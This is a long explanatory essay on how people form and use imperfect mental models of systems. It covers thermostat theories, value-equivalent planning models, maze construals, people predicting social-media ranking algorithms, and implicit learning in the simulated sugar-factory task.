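Other researchers have found that people's habits do not always match their theories. Revell (2015), in *Mental Models*, interviewed people from six households in near-identical university housing in Southampton, England, most of them newly arrived from warm countries. Four of the six held a version of the feedback theory. One of the four, a woman from Malaysia, correctly described a thermometer and an automatic switch, yet her household turned the thermostat up and down as a valve theorist would. Her husband turned it up when he studied downstairs, and she turned it down when she exercised or went to bed upstairs. She thought the hall thermostat measured the temperature of the whole house and did not know that they could have used radiator valves to heat the rooms differently.

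A student from Mexico had the opposite combination. She thought that the thermostat set how much water the boiler heated, with a higher setting heating more, and she didn't mention a temperature sensor. But she left the thermostat at 20°C and let the timer run the heating, much as a feedback theorist might. A third woman left the thermostat out of her account. When she switched the boiler on by hand, it went off again after about 15 minutes, and she complained that it didn't obey her. Revell thinks that the house had probably reached the thermostat's setting. This gap in her knowledge did cause problems, since she was often cold and resorted to an electric heater. All of these habits are self-reported, so the interviews are better evidence of how people connect their beliefs with their actions than of what the heating did.

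A correct theory of the thermostat does not fully determine how people use their heating. Revell and Stanton (2015), in *When energy saving advice leads to more, rather than less, consumption*, studied three households that all held the feedback theory. In her thesis, Revell traces differences in consumption between households to misunderstandings of how the controls worked together and what made the boiler run. She later designed a control panel that showed the heating as one system and tested it in a simulation. People who used it formed better models than people with ordinary controls and kept the simulated house at the target temperature for longer. But the new panel also made the controls easier to find, so the better models may not explain all of the improvement.

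*Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (2022) looked for Kempton's two theories in a larger set of records. Researchers replaced the radiator valves in a care home in Portsmouth, England, with electronic ones that let residents choose a temperature. They obtained usable data from 47 flats between March 2019 and April 2020, with a gap from July to October. In 24.5% of the flats, residents hardly ever touched the controls. In 49%, they changed the setting occasionally, mostly when it got colder outside, which the researchers judged consistent with the feedback theory. In the remaining 26.5%, they changed it almost daily, often between the lowest and highest settings.

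The study suggests that the residents in this last group did not understand the new radiator valves and were carrying on their routine from the flats' old ones, which could only be fully open or fully closed. That routine would make them look like valve theorists. Saying they did not understand the valves may be too harsh, because the researchers inferred the residents' models from their settings without interviewing them about their theories. Someone who turns a radiator to 30°C in the morning and 10°C at night may simply want it on by day and off by night, and those settings achieve that. The residents also paid a fixed charge for heating, so the highest setting cost them nothing extra.

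### When a false belief costs something

A false belief costs its owner something only when it changes what they do, and only when the new action is worse than the one they would otherwise have taken. One can therefore work out the expected loss from a mental model by adding up over situations:

expected loss = Σ P(s) × [V(s, best action) − V(s, chosen action)]

Here, s is a situation, such as coming home to a cold house, and P(s) is how often it arises. V(s, a) is how well action a serves the person's goals in that situation. When the model leads to the best action, or one equally good, the bracketed term is zero, even if the reasoning is wrong. The Michigan families' theory of heat loss added nothing to the sum because they never faced a choice in which it would have misled them. Proxy rules, such as the belief that the CoinRun agent is seeking the coin, are harmless for the same reason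 as long as the coin stays by the wall.

To see how the frequency and size of mistakes combine, suppose three people use the same machine, each with a different false model of how it works.

- The first person chooses the wrong action in 5 uses out of 100, and each mistake costs 2. The expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per use.
- The second makes the same kind of mistake in 40 uses out of 100, and loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per use.
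- The third goes wrong only once in 1,000 uses, but that mistake costs 1,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per use.

The third person acts correctly 99.9% of the time but has the worst model of the three. They are unlikely to find this out soon, because the chance of getting through 100 uses without a mistake is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The second person will make a mistake within a few uses, and so has good reason to look for a better model.

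Home heating is a forgiving task by this measure, because mistakes do little harm and a person who has turned the dial too far will feel hot and can turn it back. Revell similarly concludes from a review of earlier research that a simplified model, or none, may be enough for simple devices and minor errors, but that people may need a more accurate one if errors have serious consequences or if they will have to work out why something has gone wrong.

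The formula is hard to use in practice. It requires knowing which situations will arise and how often, and the frequencies from last winter may not hold after the household moves or replaces its boiler. A person's mental model can also affect which situations they face, as when someone who holds the valve theory overheats the house and then has to decide how to cool it. Finally, the value of an action depends on the person. Bill and a neighbour with the same theory might act differently because only Bill thinks turning the heat right up is sinful.

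The sum also leaves out the effort of acquiring a better model. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that a model of causes and effects is useful to people only insofar as it leads to useful actions, and that machine learning researchers should likewise aim for "good enough" models that balance simplicity and ease of learning against performance. Their argument is theoretical, but researchers have worked out parts of it mathematically for artificial agents and tested parts of it on people.

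### Models that programs use for planning

Some reinforcement learning agents plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Engineers usually train this model to predict what happens next as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model with limited capacity should focus on what affects planning.

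Their definition starts from a standard step in planning called a Bellman update. The agent has a provisional score v for every situation, and it revises the score for situation s by looking one step ahead:

new score for s = expected value of [r + γ v(s′)]

Here r, γ and the next situation, s′, mean the same as in the earlier Q-learning formula. The expected value is an average over the actions a policy might take and what might happen next. It depends on the agent's model, which supplies the rewards and the probability of each s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of scoring functions if they give the same new scores for every policy and function in those sets.

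A robot's model might wrongly predict that a corridor leads to the kitchen when it leads to the dining room. If the robot scores rooms only by their distance from its charger, and these two rooms are equally far from it, the false model gives the same updates as a true one. If the robot's owner also wants it to fetch cups, it will need to score the kitchen above the dining room, and the error will start to affect its plans.

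Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can never enlarge the set of value-equivalent models and may shrink it. A perfectly accurate model always belongs to the set if it is among the models being considered. It is the only model left if the agent has to handle every possible policy and function.

The paper also gives a limit on how much value-equivalent descriptions can vary. In a world with S situations and A actions, a full description of what leads to what has (S − 1) × S × A independent numbers. If the agent uses m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others in a sense the paper defines, at most S × (S × A − m × k) numbers remain free to vary. For 10 situations and 4 actions, the full description has 360 independent numbers. Up to 300 of them can remain free with 2 policies and 5 functions, and none can with 4 policies and 10 functions.

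They also showed that the model that best fits the observed events may not be value equivalent, even when another available model is, so training for accurate prediction can miss a model that would have been perfect for planning. They compared the two approaches on three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that planned with models trained for value equivalence did better overall, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up, builds on the same principle and likewise criticises conventional training because it may model irrelevant parts of the environment.

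The theory assumes that the agent always knows which situation it is in, and that somebody can say in advance which policies and functions matter. It is also stricter than everyday life requires, since a householder only needs to know which thermostat setting is best, not the correct score for every setting. A valve theorist could be badly wrong about the furnace's output at each setting and still choose well. Nobody has shown that householders' beliefs meet the mathematical definition, so the theorems support the thermostat argument only by analogy. But they explain precisely why the same false model can be fine for someone who only turns the dial and useless for someone who has to repair the thermostat or design a new one.

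### What people leave out when they plan

Experiments on human planning suggest that people also tailor their models to the task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven obstacles, all in plain view. The researchers proposed that people plan with a "construal", a simplified version of the maze that includes only some of the obstacles. They define its worth as

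value of a construal = how well the resulting plan works in the real maze − number of obstacles included

A construal loses one point for each step to the goal and one for each obstacle it includes. Including an obstacle is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the route by more than one step. Steps are counted in the real maze, so a plan that looks short but runs into an obstacle missing from the construal scores badly.

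In the first experiment, 161 people each completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the formula ranked higher. Such ratings might only reflect what people had looked at or passed, so the researchers also designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but crucial to choosing it. They then tested 78 people's memory for where the obstacles had been. Other participants looked at the same patterns for the same length of time without planning, or followed a trail of markers along somebody else's route. The formula still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers allowed for what these other groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the higher-ranked ones and look at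 them for longer.

The researchers also compared their account with ten alternatives, including distance from the route and various ways of searching for a path without simplifying the maze. On each of nine measures, leaving out their own predictor caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is good evidence that people pay most attention to the details that could change their plan, but weaker evidence about how they pick out those details. To find the best construal, the researchers' program planned a route for every combination of obstacles, 128 for each maze. This method wouldn't save a person any effort, and Ho and colleagues say it isn't meant to describe how people think.

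*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical procedure. A person starts simulating what will happen with very few objects in mind. The simulation guides where they look next, and they add anything they see there that could matter before continuing. A computer version of this process makes useful predictions even though it includes only a small share of the objects.

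The maze results apply only partly to thermostats and learned agents. The participants could see every obstacle, so they could check whether one mattered before ignoring it. Their simplified mazes were also incomplete rather than false, whereas Bill's account of the thermostat left out the temperature sensor and put an imaginary valve in its place. The woman in Southampton who left the thermostat out of her account of the heating had never considered it, so she had not judged it irrelevant, and she could not tell from the boiler's behaviour that it was the part she needed.

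## Predicting an algorithm from its behaviour alone

Social media platforms rarely explain exactly how they order posts, so users guess the rule from the posts they see. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,250 people could do this with 25 ranking algorithms. Participants predicted some of the algorithms well, including some that relied on large neural networks, but were hardly better than chance on others, including one that did little more than count commas.

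These algorithms rank posts and, unlike a game-playing agent, do not act in a changing world. Thirteen used a neural network for at least part of the score, and the rest were formulas. Because the researchers had chosen every rule, they could check people's explanations as well as their predictions. Gero and colleagues had to work out what WordBot did before they could do the same.

### The experiment

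The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm. The posts were political and came from Twitter/X users' home feeds. Each post showed its text, date, time, and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets.

Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It contained six posts that the algorithm had ranked very high and six that it had ranked very low, and they could add more. Their instructions were to work out the ranking rule for themselves. They then answered ten training questions. For each one, they saw two new posts, predicted which the algorithm would rank higher, and learned at once whether they were right.

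The test consisted of 30 more questions of this kind without feedback. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer beyond 15, the average score from guessing. Afterwards they described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated each description from 0 (no real match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match).

Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Choosing between them is much easier than choosing between two neighbouring posts in a feed, so all the scores are for clear cases.

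The researchers had preregistered the experiment, meaning that they published their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance.

### Available, compact and aligned

To predict an algorithm, a person has to notice what it responds to, form an idea of the rule, and apply that idea to new cases. Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each step. For each condition, the table gives an algorithm from the experiment that fails it but meets the other two.

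| Condition | What it means | Algorithm that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes to mind easily in this setting | Ranks posts by the proportion of their punctuation marks that are commas |
| Compact | People can hold the rule in mind as a single idea | Takes likes minus 20 times retweets, and divides by views |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way | Ranks posts by likes, but swaps some of them at random |

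"Aligned" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety, where it usually means that a system has the goals and values its makers intended. Here, a toxicity filter is aligned with a user if it labels the same posts toxic as the user would.

All three conditions depend on the user and the setting as well as the algorithm. Likes are available partly because the screen shows them under every post. A doctor may see one disorder where a patient sees a list of separate symptoms. Older research on learning also supports the second condition. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, a review article, concludes that people's ability to learn a concept depends heavily on its complexity.

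However, a simple concept can require a great deal of computation. One of the 25 algorithms ranked posts by severe toxicity, using scores from a neural network that real platforms use for moderation. No one could follow the network's calculations, but a reader needs only the familiar idea of toxicity to predict the result. According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions, however much it computes.

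### How well people predicted

Five algorithms met all three conditions. One ranked the most-liked posts first, and the others did the same for the newest, most toxic, most factually presented and best-written posts. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated each post on the last two qualities. Participants averaged 85% on these five algorithms and 54% on the other 20. The lowest average among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the rest was 61.6%.

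The likes algorithm was easier to predict than the other four. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among those four, although one only compares dates and the other three use neural networks. Complexity inside the algorithm therefore didn't prevent people from predicting it. But the researchers had chosen a familiar concept for each neural network to score, and had judged that it did so accurately. An agent trained by reward may not have learned the familiar concept its designers had in mind. The CoinRun agent's designers intended it to pursue the coin, for example, but it learned something else.

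The claim that all three conditions are necessary is harder to establish. In the statistical analysis, no single condition or pair had a significant effect, while meeting all three multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 6.2, beyond the effects of the separate conditions and pairs. But the estimates for single conditions were imprecise. The estimate for alignment alone is compatible with accuracy changing from about 48% to anywhere between roughly 46% and 70%. Two algorithms that each failed one condition, the noisy version of the likes ranking and one that favoured posts mentioning time, also scored slightly above 60%. Algorithms can meet the conditions to different degrees, so "if and only if" is too strong.

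The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which conditions. They give a reason for each decision and suggest how others could measure the conditions instead. To measure availability, for example, one could show people a feed and count how many list the right concept among their guesses.

### How many people found the rule

Participants whose description matched the rule completely got 97.5% of the test questions right, those with a strong match got 90%, and those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%. The main difficulty was finding the right idea, since people who had it rarely struggled to apply it. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a strong or complete match, and 125 of these were in the five favourable groups.

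Popowski and colleagues also report that 61% of the participants in the favourable groups had a strong or complete match, which does not fit these counts. The five groups had about 50 people each, so the 125 who had such a match were about half of the 250. Sixty-one percent of 250 would be about 152 people, more than the researchers counted in the whole experiment. The 61% could still be right if the five groups had only about 205 members in total, or if the calculation left some people out. But the researchers had planned for 50 people per algorithm and mention no such exclusion, so about half is more likely.

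Whether half or 61% of participants in the favourable groups found the rule, the share was far higher than in the other groups, where fewer than 1% found it. In either case, many people predicted well without it. Because the group average was 85%, those in the favourable groups who lacked a good match must have averaged between 73% and 80% if half had found the rule, or between 65% and 77% if 61% had.

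### Wrong rules that score well

Many of these people were probably using proxy rules. In the likes group, participants often said that the algorithm also counted retweets, replies or views. It did not, but posts with many likes tend to have many of these too. The researchers measured such overlaps by counting how often two rankings would put the same post of a pair on top. The table shows some of their results and two columns calculated from them, which give the average test score of someone who always follows the proxy rule and the chance that the rule would give the right answer to all ten training questions.

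| True ranking | Proxy rule | Agreement | Average score out of 30 | Chance of no error in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Retweets | 100% | 30 | 100% |
| Writing quality | Low toxicity | 85% | 25.5 | 20% |
| Likes, retweets and views formula | Retweets | 82% | 24.6 | 14% |
| Factual presentation | Low toxicity | 77% | 23.1 | 7% |
| Newest first | Right-wing content | 72% | 21.6 | 4% |

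Someone using a proxy with 82% agreement would thus get about 25 of 30 answers right. If they misapplied the proxy on 2.5% of the pairs, the error rate of participants with a fully correct model, they would still average about 80%. They would do nearly as well as the average participant in the five favourable groups despite having misunderstood the algorithm.

Even in the favourable writing-quality group, high accuracy does not show that most people had recognised the concept. Participants averaged at least 79.6%, but few described the rule completely, and someone who just put the less toxic post first would have scored 85%.

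One participant predicted the rankings of the formula that combines likes, retweets and views by putting the post with fewer words on top. She said that "more often than not I was always proven right", and she scored 26 out of 30 (87%). The formula doesn't use post length, so length must have been correlated with the ranking in this collection of posts.

A good proxy only helps people who think of it. The retweet rule would have scored 82% on the same formula, and every post showed its retweet count, but the group averaged no more than about 60%. The researchers do not say whether the rule ranks posts with more or fewer retweets first. It presumably puts those with fewer first, since the formula subtracts retweets, but most people would expect the opposite from a social media feed.

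### Could the high scorers have been lucky?

Across the experiment, 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a model that matched the true rule poorly or not at all. That is about 100 people. A score of 80% means at least 24 correct answers out of 30, and the chance of reaching it by tossing a coin for each answer is

P(24 or more) = [C(30,24) + C(30,25) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0007

Here C(30,24) is the number of ways to choose which 24 answers are correct. If 1,250 people all guessed, about one would do this well. Even if everyone understood enough to get 60% of the questions right on average, only about 21 would reach 80%, so luck cannot explain most of the 100.

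This does not prove that each of them used the rule they described. Some had partly correct models, and others may have picked up a pattern they could not put into words. A proxy is the best explanation when someone states a definite rule that agrees with the ranking, as with retweets and likes.

### When the correlation disappears

If the posts changed so that retweets were no longer related to the formula's ranking, someone following the retweet rule would average 15 correct answers instead of 24.6. If the correlation reversed, so that the rule agreed with the ranking on only 18% of pairs, the average would be 5.4, much worse than guessing.

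Some of the correlations in the experiment seemed unlikely to hold for other batches of posts. Two participants had near-perfect scores on an algorithm that ranked posts by their number of first-person pronouns, using the rule that posts 15, 16 or 17 days old should go lower.

Popowski and colleagues had tested the effect of such correlations before the main experiment. A preregistered study included an algorithm that divided likes by views. They expected people to fail on it because it was not compact, but participants did significantly better than chance. Many described rules that did not involve the ratio, and a simulation showed that such rules could account for the extra accuracy. The researchers then ran a second study with posts chosen so that those rules no longer correlated with the ranking, and accuracy fell. This is stronger evidence than the table of agreements because the researchers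 changed the correlation and observed the effect.

The main experiment excluded the likes-and-views algorithm, partly because it correlated unusually strongly with other rankings that come easily to mind, and partly because a rule with two features is a borderline case of compactness. Both stated reasons are sensible if the aim is to test the three conditions cleanly. But the gap between 85% and 54% comes partly from choosing algorithms for which proxies were less useful. The algorithms in real feeds aren't chosen this way, and people may predict some non-compact ones better than the theory implies.

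As with CoinRun, watching an agent for longer does not always reveal the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a related result about agents that choose actions using an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI picks one of two treatments, and its model predicts exactly how well each works in ordinary patients. The task is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

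The proof uses two internal models that fit the ordinary patients equally well. In one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the first would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. An observer who has seen the AI treat only ordinary patients cannot tell which model it has, or therefore which treatment it will choose for the new ones. The proof assumes that the AI always takes the action its model rates highest. In other situations, an observer can at least rule out some actions, which is more likely if the new condition was common in the cases observed.

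### Adding features to save a theory

Most proxies in the table would have failed at least once in training. More than 50 participants described adding features to a rule that had worked until then. One first used the time of posting, until "the practice threw me off when I got a few wrong". This person then added engagement (likes, replies and retweets) and considered political content. Their final theory was that newer posts came first and engagement also counted.

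Participants tended to guess familiar features. Among people whose algorithm did not use engagement, 44% thought it did. The corresponding figures were 19% for time of posting and 17% for political leaning. Some participants said they had considered likes and dates and ruled them out.

Adding a feature after an error can be reasonable, because real platforms combine many signals and a wrong answer may only mean that something else matters too. But participants who named several features hardly ever said how the algorithm weighed them, and without weights a theory predicts less with each feature added. Suppose someone believes that newer posts and posts with more likes rank higher. This predicts the order of two posts only if the newer one also has more likes, which is true of half of all pairs if the features are unrelated. Three unrelated features all favour the same post in only a quarter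 of pairs, and k features do so in 1/2^(k−1). For the other pairs, the believer can explain either result afterwards by saying that one feature outweighed the rest.

Adding features therefore made people's theories harder to disprove but no better. Participants with completely wrong models averaged 55% no matter how many features they named. Many admitted they were unsure, though the researchers also found some who were too confident in a loose collection of features. Pair 2 in the drawing game had responded to losses similarly, by crediting the network with new abilities.

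Feedback could also lead people away from the truth. One participant thought at first that the algorithm separated news from opinion, which was close to correct. But the researchers had added random errors to the factual ranking for this person's group. The person gave up the explanation because the algorithm did not apply it consistently, and ended up with "no idea". Other participants kept rules that worked only about 70% of the time.

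### From predicting a feed to using one

The experiment took about 20 minutes, and the algorithms stayed the same. Users of a real feed have months to learn and hear theories from other people, but the platform may change its algorithm during that time. Half of the feed in the experiment consisted of the posts an algorithm ranked last, which users of a real feed rarely see. Few of those users set out to find the rule. The experiment used only political posts, which probably made differences in tone and quality easier to spot. Most commercial feeds adapt to the individual user, but none of the algorithms in the experiment did. Popowski and colleagues think people might predict a personalised feed quite well with the idea "it picks what I like", but they did not test this.

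Participants also only had to predict the ranking, whereas many users want to influence it. In the likes group, someone who believed that the algorithm counted retweets could answer every question correctly, because retweets served as a perfect proxy for likes. An advertiser with the same belief who paid for a thousand retweets, but gained no likes, would waste the money because the post would not move in the ranking. The harm a false belief does depends on how the person uses it, as with a householder's false theory of the thermostat.

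There is some evidence that results from prediction tasks do not carry over to practical ones. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict how a simulated AI would judge the fat content of meals in photographs. In a second experiment, other people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice. In both, the AI explained its judgements with either photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients. People predicting the AI's judgements trusted and preferred the photographs, while those making their own trusted and preferred the lists, even though they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes with the photographs.

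Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI, while people making a decision can ignore it. Their study compared types of explanation, but participants in the feed experiment received no explanations, so the study does not show that people who predicted the feed well would have used it badly. Popowski and colleagues propose testing this, for example by seeing whether people can change a post so that it ranks higher.

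## Skill that users cannot put into words

Some participants in the feed experiment predicted an algorithm's behavior well but described its rule incorrectly. Psychologists have also studied whether people can learn to control a system without being able to explain how. Much of this research uses a simulated sugar factory that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. The factory is a fixed equation, not a learned agent.

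### Running the factory

The participant plays a manager who has to keep sugar output at 9,000 tons. On each turn they hire between 100 and 1,200 workers, in steps of 100, and then see how much sugar the factory made. Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, give the equation, which participants never see:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + N

Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the output on the previous turn. N is random noise, which is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. Output cannot fall below 1,000 tons or rise above 12,000. The game starts at 6,000 tons, and four turns might go like this:

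| Turn | Previous output | Workers hired | 2W − P | Noise | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | +1 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 800 | 16 − 7 = 9 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 800 | 16 − 9 = 7 | −1 | 6,000 |

On turn 3, the manager hires 800 people and hits the target exactly. On turn 4, the manager hires 800 again, and output drops by a third. The same workforce gives different results because high output on one turn lowers output on the next. Setting Pₜ to 9 and ignoring the noise gives W = (9 + Pₜ₋₁) / 2, so the best workforce is always halfway between the last output and the target, which would have been 900 on turn 4.

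Because of the noise, researchers count any output from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target, usually without telling participants. By this standard, someone who knew the equation and used it perfectly would be on target in about 25 of 30 turns, compared with about four for someone who hired at random.

### Better control without better answers

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments with tasks of this kind. Practice made participants better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. In a typical question, they had to predict the next output from the current output and the next workforce. Explaining the system to participants improved their answers but not their control. The explanation did improve control when participants also had to think aloud as they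 worked, although thinking aloud by itself made no difference to either score.

Participants also struggled when Berry and Broadbent asked them to write down how they had done the task. According to *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry's (1997) review of this research, many left the question blank, protesting that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the output.

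People who controlled the system well tended to answer fewer questions correctly than people who controlled it badly. Nine of the ten correlations that Berry and Broadbent calculated between the two scores were negative, with an average of −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only one of the ten was statistically significant by itself, but the average was significant.

Dienes and Fahey's 20 volunteers clearly learned something, but they were far from expert. On average, they were on target in 8.2 of their first 40 turns and 13.0 of the next 40. Perfect use of the equation would give about 33 of 40, and random hiring about five.

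### Is there a second kind of learning?

Broadbent and his colleagues proposed that people learn in two ways. One is selective and effortful, and produces knowledge they can report. In the other, which psychologists call implicit learning, people passively pick up which events go together. On this view, participants learned to run the factory mainly in the second way, while the questionnaire tested knowledge gained in the first.

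Dienes and Berry describe an experiment from 1988 that supports this idea. Participants tried to keep a simulated person at a chosen level of friendliness. In one version, the person's response depended on the participant's latest entry. In the other, it depended on the entry before that, which is much harder to notice. Advising participants to look for the rule improved their performance on the first version and worsened it on the second. Another study found that patients with amnesia, who have great difficulty consciously remembering recent events, initially ran the sugar factory as well as other people did. They fell behind only in a second session, perhaps because the others had begun to work out how the factory behaved.

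Other evidence is weaker. If implicit learning needs little attention, a second task should interfere with it less than with deliberate reasoning. One study reported this, but later attempts failed to repeat it. Dienes and Berry conclude that people do show the relevant knowledge when researchers ask for it in the right way, though the knowledge may still be implicit in the sense that people don't know they have it. Many participants said they were guessing, but as of the review nobody had tested this properly by asking them to rate their confidence in each decision.

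### Remembering what worked

A simpler account is that participants remember particular situations and what they did in them. Someone who hit the target by hiring 800 workers when output was 7,000 tons will hire 800 again when output returns to 7,000 tons. Researchers call these memories a look-up table. The table can guide a person's choices without containing any general statement about the factory, so a person relying on it would have nothing to report when asked how the factory works.

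To test this, Dienes and Fahey showed participants each of the 12 possible outputs after the training turns and asked how many workers they would hire. Participants gave a good answer for 26% of the outputs they had seen in training and 7% of the rest. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, participants likewise did no better than chance on new situations. Marescaux and two colleagues found that when people faced a situation they had previously handled correctly, they repeated their earlier response 57% of the time.

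Dienes and Fahey also asked participants which outputs they remembered seeing. Participants were no more likely to choose a good workforce for outputs they recognised than for outputs they did not. They seemed to be using memories without knowing they were remembering anything. With 20 people and 12 outputs each, a weak connection would be easy to miss, but a reanalysis of the earlier experiments gave the same result.

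### Good controllers see less of the factory

The negative correlation has another possible cause. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) argue in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* that good controllers may do badly on the questionnaire simply because they have seen less of how the factory behaves. A manager who keeps output near 9,000 tons sees the same few events, while one whose output swings between 1,000 and 12,000 tons sees many more, and the questionnaire asks about the whole range. This argument challenges a common interpretation of a finding that Berry herself had reported earlier.

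They counted how many different transitions each participant saw. A transition is an output and workforce together with the output that followed, and there are 144 combinations of output and workforce. In the first experiment, 38 students played two blocks of 30 turns and saw about 20 different transitions in each. In the second block, students who saw more transitions were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about transitions they had seen and 39% of the others.

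However, the direct correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. Buchner and colleagues suspected that the group included a few people who had mastered everything and a few who had learned nothing, since both would push the correlation upwards. A statistical method separated ten such people from the other 28, among whom the correlation was −0.73. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method sorted people by the same two scores. But the method did not use the number of transitions, which was still strongly related to both control (−0.67) and answers (0.64) among the 28.

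The second experiment partly contradicted the theory. Some of its 81 students had a new target in each of three blocks, which made them see more transitions than students with a constant target (39.5 against 31.1). They should therefore have answered more questions correctly, but they averaged 8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7 for the others. Buchner and colleagues suggest that they saw too many transitions too few times each to remember them. These students were relatively good at questions about hiring the fewest or most workers possible, which always produces the lowest or highest output. They had apparently learned this simple rule, so memory for single events cannot fully explain what they knew.

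Their argument explains the negative correlation without assuming two competing kinds of learning. It doesn't explain how the patients with amnesia performed, and Buchner and colleagues say it has no bearing on several other findings that people cite as evidence of implicit learning.

### Crude habits that score well

Five of the 38 students in the first experiment said it was important to keep the workforce at about 900 to get 9,000 tons. This is a poor description of the factory because it leaves out the previous output. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers on every turn. These managers were on target in an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, compared with 7.6 for the students in their first block and 9.1 in their second.

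The equation shows why the habit works. With W fixed at 9,

Pₜ − 9 = −(Pₜ₋₁ − 9) + N

so the distance from the target switches sign on each turn and changes by at most one. A manager who starts 3,000 tons too low will next be about 3,000 too high, then too low again, until the noise happens to bring output close to 9,000. It may then stay there for a while. The simulated managers' scores ranged from 0 to 29, so a single player's score says little about how well they understand the factory.

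The students' rule is also correct in one respect, since 900 workers will hold output at 9,000 once it is there. The rule is a fairly weak operating model, and the students had no trouble putting it into words, but a questionnaire about transitions would not have covered it.

In *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, Fum and Stocco (2003) think that most participants rely on habits like this. Their computer model has a handful of strategies, such as repeating the last choice, repeating it only if it worked, or picking a number near the target. It starts with no preference and gradually learns to favour the strategies that have succeeded most often, without learning anything about sugar production.

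Their best evidence comes from changing the target. People who practised with a target of 9,000 tons and then switched to 3,000 scored 12.8 hits in the second phase, compared with 13.2 for those who had aimed for 3,000 throughout and 10.6 for beginners with that target. The people who switched did nearly as well as those who had practised for 3,000, even though a table of responses that produced 9,000 tons should be almost useless for producing 3,000.

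A difference between the tests may explain why this seems to contradict Dienes and Fahey's finding that people know nothing about new situations. Dienes and Fahey presented unconnected situations and gave no feedback, so participants could not have used a habit such as "repeat what just worked". People may well use both memories and habits. Fum and Stocco accept that participants store some memories of the task, but deny that these matter much over so few turns.

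### Passing the skill on

People who cannot express what they know should be unable to teach it. Dienes and Berry describe a study by Stanley and colleagues that tested this. After every ten turns, participants wrote complete instructions for the task, and other people then tried to follow them. When a participant suddenly improved, it took about 40 more turns before they wrote instructions that helped other people.

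The delay suggests that participants could act on their knowledge before they could explain it. They might also have been reluctant to recommend a method until they had seen it work for a while. A reader may also misapply good advice, making the writer seem to know less than they did. McGeorge and Burton avoided this last problem by turning participants' stated methods into computer programs where possible. Only about a third of participants described a method that performed at least as well as they had.

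Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, sees little evidence for the sharp split between skill and words that earlier researchers had proposed. He finds that people can become aware of what they know about the factory and report it. The disagreement is partly about how hard researchers should try to draw this knowledge out, since people report very little when given a blank sheet of paper and much more when asked a series of specific questions.

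### What interviews and think-aloud studies can miss

A user who explains an AI agent poorly may still have a good model for operating it. Someone who says "I just get a feel for it" might have dozens of remembered cases to draw on. An interviewer will not find these cases by asking how the agent works, but might find them by describing a situation the user has met before and asking what they would do next. Dienes and Berry cite two conditions from other researchers that also apply here. A test should target the same knowledge that produces the skill, and it should be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant knowledge the person is aware of.

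A fluent explanation can mislead too. Stanley and colleagues argued that people find a general story about a system easier to express than many particular memories, so they give the story when asked for instructions. One such story about the simulated person was that you should be polite if you want politeness back. Similarly, a factory manager who hired 900 workers out of habit could explain afterwards that 900 goes with 9,000. The interviewer could not tell whether this belief had guided the choices or the manager had only just thought of it. The factory experiments do not show how often people make up explanations like this.

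Think-aloud studies reduce the problem because people have less time to tidy up their account. Berry and Broadbent found that thinking aloud did not change performance by itself, but it did when participants had also received an explanation of the system. A study that explains an AI agent to people and then has them think aloud may therefore make them more capable users than the explanation alone would at home.

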